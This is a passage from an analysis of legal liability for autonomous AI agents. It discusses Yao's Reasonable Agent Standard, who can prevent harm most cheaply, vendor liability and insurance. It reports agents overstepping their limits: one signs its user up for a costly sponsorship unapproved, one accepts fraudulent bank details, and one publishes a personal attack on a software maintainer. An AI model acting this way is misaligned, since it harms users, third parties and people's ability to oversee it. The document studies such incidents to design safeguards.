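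The floor would help the factory less. The agent that accepted the false bank details may have had none of the listed weaknesses, because the problem was that it could change those details unchecked. Lawmakers would need to add a few rules for agents, such as requiring approval for changes to payment details, and choosing them would reopen the argument about where to set the floor. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveys 123 articles on software liability and describes a debate that has gone on for decades.

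### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao's proposal deals with agents directly. One of his cases comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

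Heyneman had chosen the goal and left the method to the agent. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for harm caused by the contractor's methods. By analogy, Yao would assign responsibility to the developer, tool provider or deployer if the system let the agent agree to large payments without a spending limit or confirmation. Heyneman's share of responsibility would grow if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

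A court would use the agent's log to answer four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a person set the overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's stated purpose and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking?

Yao would apply the contractor comparison if the agent chose a harmful way of pursuing the user's goal, and would hold the developer strictly liable if it pursued a different goal altogether. The clerk had asked her agent to answer suppliers, and it accepted late bearings while doing that, so hers is a contractor case like Heyneman's.

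Yao then sets out four duties, which together make up the Reasonable Agent Standard:

| Duty | What the product must do | In the factory's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint verification | Describe each high-risk action and get confirmation first | Hold the new bank details until somebody confirms them |
| Epistemic transparency | Show sources and uncertainty when people may rely on its advice | Tell the clerk that nobody has verified the sender |
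| Runtime grounding | Check during long tasks that the agent still serves the user's goal | Renew the agent's permissions periodically |
| Forensic logging | Keep records of instructions, actions and approvals that reveal tampering | Preserve the email and the change it led to |

The first duty is the most useful and the hardest to limit. Yao defines a high-risk action as one that is irreversible, affects third parties, matters financially or has legal consequences. Every email to a supplier is irreversible and affects a third party. Read literally, the duty would require approval for each reply, and the clerk would soon approve them all without looking. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmations and that the standard needs testing. A workable version would have to distinguish a reply that confirms an order number from one that accepts a two-week delay.

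Yao argues that offering an autonomous mode does not release a vendor from responsibility. A user who knowingly turns one on after a specific warning may bear more of the blame, but has not consented to every legally significant act that follows. For example, someone who tells an agent to send replies has not agreed to let it invent accusations about a stranger. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had given it broad freedom and had not read the post.

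Yao goes further than the European directive on missing records. If the company that controlled the logging kept poor records, a court could treat the gap as evidence of a defective design and make that company disprove the claim. This would remove much of the advantage of keeping no log. But that company might sometimes be the deployer, since businesses can turn logs off or delete them. Yao often writes of "the developer or deployer" as though the injured person would not care which of them paid. Here the factory is the deployer, so its claim against the vendor depends on which of the two is responsible.

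### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another approach gives each duty to whoever can best prevent the harm. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff set out a version of this in 1972, in an article that Yao cites. Under this approach, the vendor may be responsible for some safeguards and the deployer for others.

Suppose each deployer of an agent platform has a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 through a wrong change to payment details, an average loss of $500 a year. Monitoring that sends an alert about each change would prevent 30% of these losses, saving each deployer an average of $150 a year. Setting it up costs a deployer $200 a year, mostly in staff time, but the vendor can build it once for everyone at $2 per deployer.

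| Per deployer, per year | Alerts read | Alerts almost never read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss without monitoring | $500 | $500 |
| Share of losses prevented | 30% | 0.3% |
| Value of monitoring | $150 | $1.50 |
| Net result if the deployer sets it up for $200 | $50 worse off | $198.50 worse off |
| Net result if the vendor sets it up for $2 | $148 better off | $0.50 worse off |

In the first column, a sensible deployer would not set up monitoring, but it is well worth the vendor's price, so the vendor should supply it by default. In the second column, monitoring is not worth even $2. The vendor's default pays for itself if about one deployer in 75 acts on the alerts, because a seventy-fifth of $150 is $2.

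The clerk also has to spend time reading the alerts, which the vendor can't do. If this takes two hours a year at $40 an hour, the total cost is $82 and monitoring is still worthwhile. At four hours, the total is $162 and the factory would be better off without it. False alarms can therefore make a default not worthwhile for the factory even if it costs the vendor almost nothing. The vendor could also hold each change until somebody confirms it. An unread alert would then delay a payment to a real supplier, which is annoying but usually cheaper than paying a thief.

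A vendor might not add the $2 default voluntarily, because it bears the cost while its customers get the benefit. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds a similar problem in an economic model of agents that act inside people's online accounts, where the agent's provider invests too little in safety when some of the harm falls on others. The paper proposes certification, which would give agents that meet set requirements protected access to the account. Liability would instead make the provider pay for harm it could have prevented.

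The invented figures make the rule look more precise than it would be in practice. Nobody has published a reliable yearly rate of such losses or measured how many of them an alert prevents. The conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers when the vendor's cost is a hundredth of the deployer's, but it would if the two costs were close. The rule also assigns some safeguards to the deployer. For example, the factory should check whether the line needs its bearings on Thursday, because only the factory can find that out cheaply.

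### The arguments against vendor liability

Small vendors have the strongest complaint about cost. The $2 in the example could be each deployer's share of a system that costs $20,000 a year and serves 10,000 deployers. A start-up with 50 customers would pay $400 for each, well above the $150 benefit, and would need at least 134 customers to justify building the system. Under the best-preventer rule, the start-up could be held to a lower standard or expected to buy a ready-made component. A fixed legal floor can't adjust so easily, which is a reason to limit it to a few requirements. The Atlantic Council (2022), a think tank, suggests considering a cap on damages and a narrower scope for short-lived products.

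It also warns that software supply chains make it hard to decide who should be liable. Product liability usually falls mainly on whoever sells the finished product commercially, which would spare the volunteers who write free components. The piano teacher who installs OpenClaw herself would then have nobody to sue, though few volunteers could pay a judgment anyway.

Vendors also fear paying for customers' carelessness. In an interview for TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable would hold a business liable for the damage if it gave an agent unrestricted write access to a live database. Yao would ask whether the vendor had offered a meaningful check before the damage. The two disagree about whether granting access means accepting everything the agent does with it. Montel's view is reasonable for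 an engineer who creates the access deliberately, but too harsh on a clerk who clicked "connect" because the agent would not work otherwise.

Courts can divide the loss between the two sides. If a judge found the factory 40% at fault for leaving its log unread, the factory would recover $30,000 of its $50,000. Both sides would still have a good reason to prevent such losses, the factory by watching its agent and the vendor by supplying the approval step. The division would be rough, and legal fees might exceed the $50,000 loss.

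A vendor that has to pay for agents' mistakes may make its product less useful. It could block all changes to payment details, which would prevent the $500 average loss. If updating the details by hand costs the factory $2,000 a year in staff time, the block costs more than it saves. The vendor might still choose it, because the vendor would pay for the fraud and the factory would pay for the extra work. Letting an informed customer turn off a protection and accept the risk would help. But under Yao's standard the vendor would still be partly exposed, so a cautious vendor might remove the option anyway. A firmer rule would serve business customers better. Once an administrator has switched off approval for one kind of action after a clear warning, the vendor should not owe that business for losses from that action. The waiver should not affect outsiders, who never agreed to it.

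Yao argues that judges and juries could assess the design of an AI product without having to explain the model's output, which even its developers cannot fully do. They would check whether the product had a confirmation step, a usable log and the other required features. Courts already do something similar for banks. The Choice Escrow decision, for example, depended partly on a safeguard that the customer had refused. Some disputes would be harder, such as whether accepting a late delivery was serious enough to need confirmation. Expert witnesses would disagree about that, but the factory's purchasing manager could explain most of the issue to a jury without mentioning language models.

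### What insurers could add

Insurance can pay the factory without a long argument over fault. Yao reports that the insurer HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. He suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with confirmation steps and good logs, and more for agents that run without limits. Montel expects a stronger effect, arguing that if insurers refused to cover companies whose agents lacked firm limits and monitoring, developers would have to build both in from the start. He was describing what insurers might do, and Tenable, which sells security products, would gain from such a requirement.

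An insurer that required monitoring would have to define the term. Otherwise, it could later refuse to pay the factory because nobody had read the log. The insurer could usefully ask on the application form who receives an alert about changed bank details and how quickly that person must respond.

A cyber insurance policy does not guarantee payment, and even a large airline may have to go to court over a claim. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer told an Illinois federal court it owed United Airlines nothing for the 2024 outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full. The dispute therefore does not show that cyber policies exclude a vendor's mistakes.

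Yao warns that insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm if a careless vendor pays the same premium as a careful one. Progress Software's customers gained nothing directly from its $15 million policy. CrowdStrike offers a more promising model for customers who buy its Falcon Complete service. They get a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach, and CrowdStrike insures itself against the claims.

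An agent vendor could sell a similar warranty for misdirected payments, provided the customer leaves the alerts on and names someone to answer them. With the invented figures above, the average loss with monitoring would be $350 a year, so the vendor would have to charge at least that much. The factory could compare that price with the cost of having the clerk call each supplier before a change takes effect.
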